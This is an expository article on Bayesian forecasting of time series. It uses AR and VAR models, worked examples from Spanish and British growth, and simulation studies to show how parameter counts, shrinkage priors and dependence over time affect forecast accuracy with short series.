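# Bayesian forecasting of time series: the cost of many parameters and of dependence, and when short series favour Bayesian models

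## What a Bayesian forecast of a time series is

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as a country's yearly economic growth or a shop's weekly sales. Forecasting it means using the values so far to estimate what later values are likely to be. Most statistical methods do this with a model, an equation containing unknown numbers called parameters. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability distribution over the possible parameter values, updates it with the observed series, and averages the forecasts from those values, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

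The idea is old, but difficult calculations limited its use. According to Steel's *Bayesian Time Series Analysis*, only a few specialists could carry them out before 1990, and only for a restricted set of models. Computer simulation changed that. *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2022) reviews uses that now range from macroeconomics to electricity demand.

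### Forty years of Spanish growth

Spain's annual growth in gross domestic product from 1962 to 2001 makes a series of forty numbers. Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, used it to forecast the following ten years, and did the same for the United Kingdom. Their model was a first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + error(t)

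Growth this year is a constant c, plus a fraction φ of last year's growth, plus a new shock from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (An AR(p) model uses the last p values in the same way, each with its own coefficient.) For Spain the least-squares estimates were c = 1.25, φ = 0.65 and σ = 1.83 percentage points. These imply a long-run average of c/(1 − φ), about 3.6% a year. If growth is two points above that average one year, its expected value the next year is 1.3 points above it.

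Forty observations, however, are too few to estimate φ precisely. The standard error of the Spanish estimate is about 0.12, using the standard approximation √((1 − φ²)/n), so the true value could plausibly be 0.5 or 0.8.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior, predictive

Suppose for simplicity that φ can only be 0.3 or 0.7, and that the forecaster thinks the two equally likely before seeing any data. These equal probabilities are the prior distribution. Growth is then 3 points above its average in one year and 2 points above it in the next. Given the first year, the model's expected growth for the second year is 0.9 points above average if φ = 0.3 and 2.1 points above if φ = 0.7. The likelihood of each value of φ is the probability of the second year's observed growth under that value. With σ = 1.8, the likelihood is about 20% higher for φ = 0.7. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling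 so that the results sum to one gives the posterior distribution, which is 55% for φ = 0.7 and 45% for φ = 0.3.

A year of data has moved the odds only from 50–50 to 55–45. Shocks of nearly two points are much larger than the difference between the candidates, so it takes many years of data to tell them apart.

With a continuous range of values and all the parameters unknown at once, the same steps become Bayes' rule. Write θ for the parameters (here c, φ and σ) and y for the observed series:

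p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) · p(θ) / p(y)

The term p(θ) is the prior, p(y | θ) the likelihood and p(θ | y) the posterior. The divisor p(y) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model and its prior. Here it only rescales the product of the prior and the likelihood, but it matters more when the forecaster compares models.

The forecast itself is the predictive distribution, an average of the forecasts under each parameter value, weighted by the posterior:

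p(y(T+1) | y) = ∫ p(y(T+1) | θ, y) · p(θ | y) dθ

In the two-value example, the expected value for the third year is 0.6 points above average if φ is 0.3 and 1.4 if φ is 0.7. The predictive distribution mixes the two cases. Its mean is 1.04, and its variance is 3.40, of which 3.24 comes from the third year's shock and 0.16 from uncertainty about φ. A plug-in forecast would treat the better-fitting value, 0.7, as the true one, giving a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 3.24.

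For most realistic models, nobody can work out the integral on paper. QuantEcon's lecture *Forecasting an AR(1) Process* shows, with code, the usual alternative. The forecaster draws a pair of parameter values from the posterior, simulates one future path of the series with them, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting paths are a sample from the predictive distribution, and they can also be used to estimate quantities that are hard to derive directly, such as the time until the next recession. The hard part is drawing from the posterior, which for larger models usually requires Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a simulation method that produces a sequence of dependent samples.

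### How much the plug-in forecast leaves out

The simplest case is a series with no dependence over time, where we forecast the nth observation from n − 1 past observations, all drawn from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes two forecasts for this case. The plug-in forecast is a normal distribution centred on the sample average with variance 1. The Bayesian predictive distribution has the same centre but variance 1 + 1/(n − 1). The extra term accounts for the error in the sample average. It adds 20% to the variance with five past observations and 2% with fifty.

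For an autoregression the correction has the same character. The plug-in 90% interval for next year is the point forecast plus or minus 1.645·s, where s is the estimate of σ. With a flat prior (one that favours no values of the coefficients or of log σ), the Bayesian interval is

forecast ± t · s · √(1 + h)

Here t comes from Student's t distribution, whose fatter tails account for σ also being uncertain, and h measures how uncertain the coefficients are, given the most recent value of the series. For Spain t is about 1.69 and h about 0.03. Helske and Nyblom found the following 90% intervals, in per cent growth. Coverage is the share of outcomes that would fall inside such intervals if growth followed an AR(1) with the estimated coefficients.

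| Forecast | Plug-in interval | Bayesian interval, flat prior | Plug-in coverage | Bayesian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1 year ahead | −0.32 to 6.04 | −0.45 to 6.16 | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| UK, 10 years ahead | −0.69 to 6.09 | −0.96 to 6.39 | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| Spain, 1 year ahead | 0.62 to 6.65 | 0.50 to 6.77 | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| Spain, 10 years ahead | −0.40 to 7.52 | −1.07 to 8.01 | 85.0% | 89.2% |

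One year ahead, the Bayesian interval for Spain is 4% wider. Ten years ahead it is 15% wider, because the variance of a distant forecast is close to σ²/(1 − φ²), which rises steeply with φ. The variance is 2.5 times σ² if φ is 0.77 and 1.4 times σ² if φ is 0.53. The average of these multiples is 1.9, above the 1.7 that comes from plugging in 0.65. Uncertainty about persistence therefore widens the forecast interval even when the estimate is right on average.

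These gains are modest and shrink with more data. With 100 observations and φ = 0.5, Helske and Nyblom found that the plug-in interval ten steps ahead had roughly the right coverage. The one-step correction is also not exclusively Bayesian, since textbooks give the same formula for ordinary regression. A flat prior mainly widens the interval to account for uncertainty about the parameters.

The choice of prior can matter a lot, though, even between priors meant to be neutral. When Helske and Nyblom replaced the flat prior with Jeffreys's prior, a standard rule for expressing ignorance, the upper limit for Spain ten years ahead rose from 8.0% to 9.8%. They attribute this to the start of the series, which was far from the long-run average and so gave extra weight to high values of φ. Steel says that predictions are often much more sensitive to the prior than parameter estimates are.

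### What else can go wrong with a forecast

R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) lists four sources of forecast uncertainty: the parameter estimates, the random shocks still to come, the choice of model, and the possibility that the future will not continue the pattern of the past. For exponential smoothing models, which forecast from weighted averages of past values, the post reports that nominal 95% intervals contained only 71% to 87% of later outcomes. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) similarly says that intervals are too narrow because the usual formulas take the best-fitting model as given, and models tend to forecast new data worse than they fit the old.

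A Bayesian can treat the choice of model in the same way as the parameters. The forecaster gives each candidate model a prior probability, multiplies it by the model's marginal likelihood, and rescales the products to sum to one. The results are the weights for averaging the models' predictive distributions. Martin and colleagues describe this model averaging for a finite list of candidates. It helps only to the extent that the list contains a model close to the truth.

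Averaging over φ allows for uncertainty about φ, but not for a shock such as a banking crisis. In 2009, after the financial crisis, growth in both Spain and the UK fell below the 90% intervals, both Bayesian and plug-in. Helske and Nyblom calculated that reaching the 2009 values would have required a 99.2% interval for Spain and a 99.8% interval for the UK.

### Two larger families of model

The AR(1) has one series and fixed coefficients. Much of the difficulty in Bayesian forecasting comes from relaxing one or the other.

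A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series together, each from the past values of all of them:

y(t) = c + A₁·y(t−1) + … + A_p·y(t−p) + error(t)

Now y(t) is a list of values, such as growth, inflation and an interest rate, and each A is a table of coefficients with one row and one column per series.

A state-space model has unobserved quantities, called states, that evolve over time and generate the observations:

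y(t) = F·s(t) + v(t),  s(t) = G·s(t−1) + w(t)

The state s(t) might be a slowly moving trend, v(t) is the noise in measuring it, and w(t) is the shock that moves it. F and G are known or estimated numbers that connect these quantities, and they can vary over time. The forecaster also needs a prior for the initial state.

### Scoring a forecast

Some measures use only a forecast's single best guess. One is root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. It is in the units of the series, and the squaring makes large misses dominate it. RMSE does not depend on the width of an interval. The two one-year intervals for Spain are both centred on 3.63%, so an RMSE computed from their centres would be the same for both.

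To compare errors across series of different sizes, forecasters rescale them. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) averages

200 · |actual − forecast| / (|actual| + |forecast|)

The sMAPE runs from 0 to 200 and is unreliable when values are near zero. If growth is 0.1% against a forecast of 1%, the sMAPE is 164, although the forecast missed by only 0.9 percentage points. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* introduced the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the forecast's average absolute error by that of a naive forecast on the past data. The naive forecast repeats the last value, or the value one season ago. A MASE below 1 means the method's average error was smaller than the naive forecast's. The seasonal version cannot be computed with less than one full season of history, so software guides such as Yohou's *How to Handle Short Series* fall back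 on percentage errors.

Other measures apply to the whole distribution, or to an interval from it. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval, and it should be about 90% for a 90% interval. Coverage is noisy on a single short series. With ten independent outcomes, the measured coverage of a perfectly calibrated 90% interval has a standard error of more than nine percentage points. A forecaster can also inflate coverage by making the interval very wide.

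The interval score avoids this problem by also penalizing width. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) gives the score as the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval, if it does. Lower is better. For the ten-year intervals for Spain, α is 0.1, so the multiplier is 20. If growth turned out to be 3%, the narrower plug-in interval would score better, with 7.9 against 9.1 for the Bayesian one. If growth turned out to be −3%, the Bayesian interval would score better, with 48 against 60.

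The log score is the logarithm of the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the probability density) that the forecast gave to the outcome. Higher is better, though some papers flip the sign. The log score and the interval score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters can do no better on average than to report what they believe. The two scores can still rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one centred on 60 with a wide spread and the other centred on 80 and slightly narrower, when the outcome is 190. The first has the better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its fatter tail gave 190 slightly more probability. The second has the better weighted average of interval scores because it was closer to the outcome, and it was arguably more useful for someone planning hospital beds.

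### What counts as short

Forty observations were enough to fit three parameters to Spanish growth, though not precisely, but they would be far too few for a large VAR. *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on the forecasting blog Hyndsight, argues that the number of observations a model needs depends on how many parameters it has and how noisy the data are, and that the popular minimum of 30 is unjustified. Seasonality alone can use up most of a small sample, since a separate effect for each month takes eleven parameters.

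The post also shows what happens without a prior. An automatic procedure chose a model for each of the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in an early forecasting competition, using a criterion that rewards fit but penalizes each extra parameter. For 127 of them, it chose a model with at most one parameter, because the series had too little data to justify more.

A long series can also be short in this sense. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection* points out that if the process changed at some unknown date, forecasting from the whole history is probably worse than using only the part since the change, which may be short.

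A prior can also help estimate a model's parameters, by adding information from outside the series. Whether this improves the forecast depends on the prior. Clive Granger's 1986 verdict, quoted by Martin and colleagues, was that "a good Bayesian will beat a non-Bayesian", but a bad one will do worse. Two questions remain. Why does the Bayesian calculation get harder as models take on more parameters and more dependence, and why is it worth doing when averaging over a flat prior on forty observations widened a one-year interval by only 4%?

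## How the number of parameters grows, and what it costs a forecast

The model of Spanish growth had three parameters. A VAR that forecasts Spanish and British growth together from the previous year's values has nine. Each country's equation has a constant and coefficients on Spanish and British growth, which makes six parameters, and the other three are the two variances and the covariance of the shocks.

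With n series and p lags, each equation has a constant and np lag coefficients, so the n equations have n(np + 1) coefficients. The shocks add n variances and n(n − 1)/2 covariances, or n(n + 1)/2 parameters in all. Seven quarterly series with four lags require 7 × 29 = 203 coefficients and 28 variances and covariances, a total of 231. Twenty series with four lags require 1,620 and 210, a total of 1,830.

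Doubling the number of lags roughly doubles the number of coefficients. Doubling the number of series roughly quadruples it but only doubles the amount of data. Fifty years of quarterly data supply 1,400 numbers on seven series, about six per parameter, and 4,000 numbers on 20 series, about two per parameter. Koop (2017), in *Bayesian Methods for Empirical Macroeconomics with Big Data*, counts 40,000 lag coefficients and 5,050 variances and covariances for 100 quarterly series with four lags. Monthly models often use more lags, which can raise the count above 100,000.

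### Seasons and changing variances

In a VAR every equation needs its own seasonal effects, so 11 monthly effects become 220 coefficients for 20 series. Smooth seasonal curves need fewer coefficients. Katz, Medina and Weiss (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Priors in the Bayesian Dirichlet Auto-Regressive Moving Average Model*, modelled how each day's trading in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was divided among eleven sectors. The shares add up to one, so ten equations are enough. Ten lags of ten quantities in ten equations make 1,000 coefficients. Sine and cosine waves for the trading week and the trading year add 14 per equation, or 140 in all, whereas a separate effect for each of the 252 or so trading days in a year would add about 2,500. Ten constants and 15 terms for how variable the shares are bring the total to 1,165.

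Long lags can also capture a seasonal pattern, but they use many more coefficients. *Scalable estimation of VARMA models* (2026) compares models of eleven hourly series with a daily cycle. A plain VAR needed 48 lags, or 5,808 coefficients. A model with separate terms for the same hour on earlier days needed 1,936, and it forecast the next hour 1.8% more accurately.

Economic series are also volatile in some decades and calm in others. A model can allow for this by letting the shocks switch between several regimes, each with its own variances and covariances. Koop cites work by Sims and Zha in which the best-fitting model had nine regimes. With seven series, nine regimes require 252 variances and covariances instead of 28. A model can instead let each variance drift every quarter. Seven series over fifty years then have 1,400 unobserved variances, as many as there are observations, and the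 forecaster can estimate them only because the model ties each variance closely to the one before. *Data-based priors for vector autoregressions with drifting coefficients* (Korobilis, 2014) lets the lag coefficients drift as well, which multiplies the number of unknowns again.

### What each coefficient adds to the forecast error

A forecaster has to estimate every one of these coefficients, and every estimate is a little wrong. The error of a one-step forecast is therefore next period's shock plus the effect of the wrong coefficients. When least squares estimates an equation with k regressors (the quantities on its right-hand side) from T observations, the expected squared error is

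σ² · (1 + k/(T − k − 1))

Here σ² is the variance of the shock, which no forecaster can avoid. Leeb (2008), in *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction*, gives an equivalent formula, which is exact when the observations are independent, all the variables are normal with mean zero, and the equation has no intercept. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) contains a short proof:

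1. Put the past regressors in a table X with T rows and k columns. The least-squares coefficients miss the true ones by random amounts whose covariance matrix is σ²(X′X)⁻¹.
2. A new set of regressors, with covariance matrix Σ, turns these misses into a forecast error. Its average square is σ² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ(X′X)⁻¹.
3. X′X is on average TΣ. If it always equalled its average, the trace would be k/T, so each coefficient would add σ²/T to the squared error.
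4. In some samples, though, the regressors happen to move together, and the data then say very little about their separate effects. These samples push the average of (X′X)⁻¹ up to Σ⁻¹/(T − k − 1), and the trace becomes k/(T − k − 1).

With 12 regressors and 40 observations, the factor is 1 + 12/27, or about 1.44. With 200 observations it is about 1.06. The simpler rule of 1 + k/T would give 1.30 for the short sample, so it understates the factor when the factor is large. These factors are averages, and the values for individual samples vary more when the samples are short. Leeb's variance formula implies a standard deviation of 0.23 with 40 observations and 0.03 with 200.

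A VAR meets Leeb's conditions only roughly, because its regressors are past values of the series it forecasts and its equations usually have intercepts. Counting the intercept as one more regressor gives the following approximate factors for VARs with four lags.

| Series | Coefficients per equation | All parameters | Factor, T = 100 | Factor, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
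| 3 | 13 | 45 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 29 | 231 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 81 | 1,830 | 5.50 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 401 | 45,150 | no unique estimate | no unique estimate |

The error that estimation adds to each equation's forecast depends on the number of coefficients in the equation relative to the number of dates. With least squares, 25 years of quarterly data are plenty for a model of one series but nearly useless for a model of 20. The factors in the table apply to mean squared error, and RMSE rises by their square root, so the 5.50 means an RMSE about 2.3 times that of a forecaster who knew the coefficients.

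An analyst cannot see this in the fit to past data, because an equation with more coefficients can follow the shocks in the sample more closely. With 12 regressors and 40 observations, the average squared residual is about 0.70σ², while the average squared forecast error is 1.44σ². An analyst who judged the model by its residuals would therefore expect squared forecast errors about half as large as they will be on average.

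Rules for choosing the number of lags are meant to correct for this, but some do it badly when k is large relative to T. Leeb shows that the Akaike information criterion, a common rule that adds a penalty for each parameter, then understates the forecast error. The understatement is about a third when there are half as many regressors as observations, and it grows with the size of the model, so the rule tends to favour models that are too big. Under Leeb's conditions, multiplying the residual variance, RSS/(T − k), where RSS is the sum of squared residuals, by (T − 1)/(T − 1 − k) gives an estimate that is right on average.

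### Why a flat prior does not escape the cost

A Bayesian who uses a flat prior faces the same cost, because the posterior mean of the coefficients is then the least-squares estimate. For a regression with a normal prior and known shock variance, scaled to one, the posterior mean is

(V⁻¹ + X′X)⁻¹ (V⁻¹b + X′y)

where b is the prior mean and V the prior covariance matrix. As Koop explains, a larger V means less shrinkage towards b. In the limit V⁻¹ vanishes, leaving (X′X)⁻¹X′y, which is least squares. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, show the same for a VAR. They write the weight on the prior as λ. At λ = 0 the posterior mean is the maximum likelihood estimate, and as λ goes to infinity it becomes the prior mean.

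The forecast has the same centre and therefore the same squared error, and only the interval changes. The correction that widened Spain's one-year interval by 4% would widen an interval by about 24% with 12 regressors and the same 40 observations. The wider interval would accurately reflect how poor the forecast is, but only a prior that carries some information can improve the forecast itself.

A flat prior fails when an equation has more coefficients than observations. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the past perfectly, X′X has no inverse, and the posterior cannot be made to integrate to one. Any prior with finite variance removes the problem, since V⁻¹ + X′X always has an inverse. But as Koop points out, the prior then matters more, because the data cannot correct it for combinations of coefficients about which they contain no information.

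*MACROCAST* (2026) describes a general-purpose model for economic forecasting, trained partly on data from Bayesian VARs of about 126 monthly series. A single lag requires 15,876 coefficients, but the series in the earliest data sets have only 200 to 500 observations. The modellers used tighter shrinkage for the full system than for groups of up to 16 series, halving the number that sets how far the coefficients can stray from their prior means.

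Restricting the form of the coefficients also lowers the count. *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (2026) treats a VAR with one lag, in which n series need n² lag coefficients. Estimation becomes unstable when T is close to n. To address this, the paper assumes that past values affect the future only through a small number r of combinations of the series, which lowers the count to 2nr. With 100 series and three combinations, the model needs 600 coefficients instead of 10,000. The forecaster still has to choose r, and a prior meant to find it automatically proved unreliable when T was close to n.

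### Shrinkage in VARs with too many lags

Katz and Weiss (2025), in *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models*, measured how much forecast accuracy an informative prior recovers. They simulated series from VARs with one lag, fitted models to 180 observations, and tested one-step forecasts on another 20. One design used three series and a model with four lags, three more than needed. The other two used 20 series, with one lag in the first model and four in the second. Each true coefficient on the first lag had a 70% chance of being zero. They repeated each design 50 times.

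They compared five methods, all of which shrink coefficients towards zero. The horseshoe, a global-local prior, shrinks small coefficients strongly and leaves large ones nearly unchanged. The Bayesian lasso uses a prior with a sharp peak at zero. The normal prior gave every coefficient a standard deviation of 1. The two non-Bayesian methods were ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, and a method that shrinks the estimated covariances of the data. The table below shows the results for 20 series, and its last three columns describe 95% intervals for the coefficients.

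| Method | Forecast RMSE, one lag | Forecast RMSE, four lags | Coefficient RMSE, four lags | Coverage, four lags | Coverage of non-zero coefficients | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 0.325 | 0.342 | 0.039 | 97.5% | 86% | 0.167 |
| Covariance shrinkage | 0.327 | 0.365 | 0.062 | 88.2% | 67% | 0.197 |
| Ridge | 0.327 | 0.366 | 0.064 | 84.5% | 67% | 0.181 |
| Bayesian lasso | 0.326 | 0.404 | 0.104 | 96.3% | 96% | 0.432 |
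| Normal prior | 0.327 | 0.418 | 0.117 | 95.5% | 96% | 0.464 |

The choice of method hardly affected the forecasts with the correct lag, but it mattered a great deal with four lags. The shocks had a standard deviation of 0.316, which is the lowest RMSE a forecaster could expect. For least squares with 80 regressors and 176 usable observations, the formula above gives an RMSE of 0.429. The normal prior, which is very loose for coefficients that are mostly zero, did little better at 0.418. The horseshoe prior had an RMSE of 0.342 and the best forecasts in all 50 repetitions.

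Two features of the design favoured the horseshoe. More than nine in ten of the 1,600 coefficients in the four-lag model were exactly zero, which is the situation the horseshoe suits best. The horseshoe also learned its overall tightness from the data, whereas the normal prior had a fixed standard deviation. A tighter normal prior would probably have done much better, since ridge regression, which works similarly, reached 0.366.

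The horseshoe's intervals contained 97.5% of the true coefficients overall, but only 86% of the non-zero ones. The lasso and the normal prior covered 96% of the non-zero coefficients, but their intervals were on average more than twice as long as the horseshoe's. Coverage fell to 67% for ridge and covariance shrinkage.

With three series the penalty for extra lags was tiny, as the formula predicts for 12 regressors and 176 observations. The RMSE ran from 0.211 for the horseshoe to 0.215 for the normal prior. (All five figures lie below the shocks' stated standard deviation of 0.224, which no method should manage on average, so they are useful only for comparing the methods with one another.)

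Katz and Weiss then used 84 quarters of Canadian data on employment, productivity, real wages and unemployment, and fitted each method with every lag length from 1 to 12. At 12 lags, each equation has 48 coefficients and 67 usable observations, and the formula's factor is 3.7. The RMSE averaged over all lag lengths was 0.51 for the horseshoe, 0.56 for ridge, 0.60 for the lasso and for covariance shrinkage, and 0.63 for the normal prior. The errors of the lasso and the normal prior rose sharply beyond seven lags. The methods ranked as they did in the simulation, but the test covered only the four quarters of 2000, so the results are weak evidence for the size of the gaps.

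### Too many lags against too few

In these simulations, the fitted model always contained the true one. Katz, Medina and Weiss also tested the case where the fitted model is too small. They simulated six shares that sum to one from a Dirichlet model, in which the shares vary randomly around an average that depends on the past. The true process had two autoregressive lags and one moving-average lag, which is a term in the previous period's forecast error. They fitted the correct model (81 parameters), a larger one with four autoregressive and two moving-average lags (156 parameters), and a smaller one with a single autoregressive lag and no moving-average term (31 parameters). They trained each model on 80 time points and tested it on the next 20. The table gives the average RMSE over 50 repetitions.

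| Prior | Correct lags | Too many lags | Too few lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.0313 | 0.0324 | 0.0322 |
| Laplace | 0.0313 | 0.0314 | 0.0326 |
| Spike-and-slab | 0.0323 | 0.0327 | 0.0331 |
| Horseshoe | 0.0310 | 0.0305 | 0.0323 |
| Hierarchical normal | 0.0312 | 0.0305 | 0.0322 |

(The Laplace prior is that of the Bayesian lasso. The spike-and-slab prior can set a coefficient exactly to zero, and the hierarchical prior learns a common tightness for each group of coefficients.)

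Leaving out the lags raised the RMSE by 3% to 4% under every prior. Including too many lags raised it by 3.5% under the normal prior but did not raise it under the horseshoe.

The paper's text and a table of ratios give a second set of figures for the model with too many lags, and these are 3% to 6% higher. On those figures, the horseshoe did 1.6% worse than the correct model and the normal prior 9% worse. Katz and colleagues conclude that a model with too many lags and any of their four shrinkage priors is preferable to a model with too few lags. Both sets of figures support this for the horseshoe and the hierarchical prior, but on the higher figures the model with too few lags does slightly better than the Laplace and spike-and-slab priors. The gaps are also small compared with the variation between simulated series, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.0006.

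The asymmetry arises because a model with four lags becomes a two-lag model when the extra coefficients are zero, so a prior centred on zero can pull the estimates back towards the smaller model. A model with one lag cannot reproduce the effect of a second. Leaving a lag out is equivalent to using a prior that puts all its probability on a coefficient of zero, which no amount of data can change. A tight prior around zero represents nearly the same belief but lets strong evidence move the estimate away from zero.

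Still, leaving out relevant variables is not always a mistake. Leeb's formula also holds when a model does this, if σ² is replaced by the larger variance that remains given only the included variables. Suppose a forecaster using least squares has 40 observations and can include either four regressors or 12. The extra eight improve the forecast only if they cut the remaining variance by more than 23%. With 200 observations, a cut of 4% is enough. Much the same holds under a loose prior, and in the Dirichlet simulation the normal prior did no better with too many lags than with too few.

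Koop objects to small models partly because omitting a variable biases the coefficients of any others that are correlated with it. This matters a lot for estimating the effect of interest rates on inflation. It matters less for a forecast, because the biased coefficients capture whatever part of the missing variable's effect the included variables can predict, at least while the correlations stay the same. Koop also objects that choosing a small model by tests ignores the uncertainty about the choice, and this objection applies directly to forecasts. With 28 possible lag coefficients in an equation, there are about 268 million subsets to choose from.

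González-Casasús and Schorfheide calculated the trade-off in adding lags to a six-variable VAR, with coefficients estimated from American data. When one lag was enough, extra lags raised the expected forecast error, and the best amount of shrinkage increased with each lag added. When the true process had dynamics that no short VAR could capture, adding lags reduced the resulting bias. In both cases the best forecasts came from shrinking the coefficients part of the way towards the prior.

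The S&P 500 model, with 1,165 parameters, was a stress test because it had far more lags than Katz and colleagues thought necessary. They used it to forecast the sector shares for the last 126 trading days of 2023. The RMSE was 0.0358 with the normal prior, 0.0138 with the horseshoe and 0.0121 with the hierarchical prior. The roughly threefold gap between the normal and hierarchical priors is much larger than the one-step formula would predict for some 115 coefficients per equation and about 600 days. The long horizon probably explains this, because errors in the lag coefficients compound when each forecast is built on earlier ones for 126 days. The comparison shows how much the horseshoe and hierarchical priors reduced the error, but not whether ten lags were worth including, because Katz and colleagues did not report a model with fewer lags on the same data.

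## How dependence over time changes what the data can tell

Leeb's formula weighs the number of coefficients against the number of dates, as if every date supplied one full observation. When observations depend on one another, a date can supply much less, and how much less depends on the quantity the forecaster wants to estimate.

A model can include dependence between successive observations of one series, between different series at the same time, or between parameters. In an AR(1) model of annual growth, each year's growth depends on the previous year's. A heatwave makes sales at many shops move together on the same day. If every pair among 20 shops has a correlation of 0.5, their 20 sales figures give about as much information about the common average as two independent figures. A prior makes parameters dependent when, for example, it treats the coefficients of neighbouring lags as probably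 similar, so that evidence about one is also evidence about the other. Dependence between observations usually means the data contain less information than their number suggests, while dependence between parameters adds some. For a single short series, dependence over time matters most.

### The average of a persistent series

Suppose a shop has 24 months of sales records, and its monthly sales follow an AR(1) with φ = 0.8, an unknown mean μ and shocks of variance σ². Subtracting 0.8 times last month's sales from this month's leaves 0.2μ plus this month's shock. Dividing by 0.2 gives an estimate of μ with variance σ²/(1 − φ)², or 25σ². One month's sales alone give an estimate of μ with variance σ²/(1 − φ²), or about 2.8σ². The ratio of the smaller variance to the larger is (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), or 1/9. Each month after the first therefore adds a ninth as much information about μ as an independent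 observation would, and the 24 months together are equivalent to 1 + 23/9, or about 3.6, independent observations.

In a long series the first observation hardly matters, and the usual rule is that T observations are worth about T(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. For the shop this gives 2.7. Measuring more often would not help, because neighbouring weeks would be more alike than neighbouring months, and 104 weekly figures from the same process would also be worth 2.7.

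By the same rule, the forty years of Spanish growth are worth about 8.5 independent years. The standard error of the long-run average of 3.6% is then about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 under the formula for independent data. A forecast ten years ahead is centred close to that average, so uncertainty about the average adds about 12% to the forecast variance. Dependence can also make the estimated average more precise. If high values tend to follow low ones, with φ = −0.5, each observation is worth about three independent ones, because the errors partly cancel.

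### Persistence is easier to measure when it is high

The effect reverses for φ itself. The sampling variance of its least-squares estimate is about (1 − φ²)/T, as in the Spanish example, so it shrinks as φ approaches 1. Least squares estimates φ by comparing each value with the one before it, and the estimate is more precise when the earlier values are more spread out. A persistent series has this spread because it wanders far from its average. With 24 observations, the standard error is about 0.20 if φ = 0 and 0.12 if φ = 0.8.

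The variance of distant forecasts rises steeply with φ, as it did for Spain, so the smaller error does not make them safer. The variance is 1.9σ² when φ = 0.68 and 6.5σ² when φ = 0.92. Those values of φ are one standard error either side of 0.8, so even with two years of data, the shop's forecaster has a one-standard-error range for the long-run variance whose top is more than three times its bottom.

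### Why least squares underestimates persistence

The least-squares estimate is also too low on average when φ is positive. The bias is about −(1 + 3φ)/T, and a rough derivation shows that it has two sources:

1. The error of the estimate is N/D. Here D is the sum of the squared deviations of the past values from their sample average, and N is the sum of each of those deviations times the shock that followed it.
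2. If the forecaster knew the true average, N would be zero on average, because a shock is independent of everything before it. But the sample average includes values that came after the shock and that the shock raised or lowered. This makes the average of N about −σ²/(1 − φ). Since D averages about Tσ²/(1 − φ²), the result is a bias of −(1 + φ)/T.
3. N and D also move together. Shocks that happen to prolong the series' swings raise N, which pushes the estimate up, but they also make the series wander further, which raises D. Overestimates are therefore divided by a large number and underestimates by a small one. This adds −2φ/T.

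For the shop, the bias is −3.4/24, or −0.14, which is larger in size than the standard error. When φ is 0.8, the forecaster's estimate will average 0.66. A shock fades to half its size in about three months when φ is 0.8, but in less than two when φ is 0.66. Using 0.66 also makes the intervals for distant forecasts about 20% too narrow. Jarociński and Marcet (2014), in *Contrasting Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Autoregressions*, simulated 10,000 series of 100 observations with φ = 0.95 and found an average estimate of 0.91, which matches the formula.

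A forecaster can use the formula in reverse, so that an estimate of 0.65 from forty years of Spanish data suggests a true value of about 0.73. But correcting the bias makes the estimate noisier. In *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020) simulated 10,000 series for each of 191 values of φ between −0.95 and 0.95, and fitted a curve that converts an estimate into a nearly unbiased one. With 15 observations, the average bias shrank from −0.080 to −0.0015, but the variance rose from 0.055 to 0.084 and the RMSE from 0.263 to 0.286. With 30 observations, the RMSE was almost unchanged (0.171 against 0.174).

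With 15 observations, their curve moves any estimate above 0.5 to nearly 1. Making such a drastic change on so little evidence raises the variance. The averages, however, give strongly negative values of φ, which are rare in economic data, the same weight as positive ones. A forecaster who expects positive persistence can put that expectation into a prior.

### What to do with the first observation

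With a flat prior, the usual Bayesian calculation makes no similar correction and gives the least-squares estimate as the posterior mean. Jarociński and Marcet attribute this to how the calculation treats the first observation, which has no predecessor in the data.

The lecture slides *Dynamic models* list three common ways to handle the missing values before the start of a series. The forecaster can set them equal to the mean, or assume that the series had been running for a long time, so that its first observed value comes from the stationary distribution. For an AR(1), this distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ²/(1 − φ²). The third and usual approach is to take the first value as given and model only the later ones, because this turns the problem into an ordinary regression.

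Jarociński and Marcet simulated 100,000 series of 100 observations at each of 51 values of φ from 0.7 to 1.2, then looked at which true values had produced a given estimate. When the first value came from the stationary distribution, an estimate of 0.95 pointed to a true value of about 0.97, so a flat-prior Bayesian should adjust the estimate upwards, as a non-Bayesian would. Neither needed to adjust it when the first value barely depended on the parameters, because the series then typically starts very far from its average, and its long return makes the estimate of φ so precise that the bias nearly vanishes.

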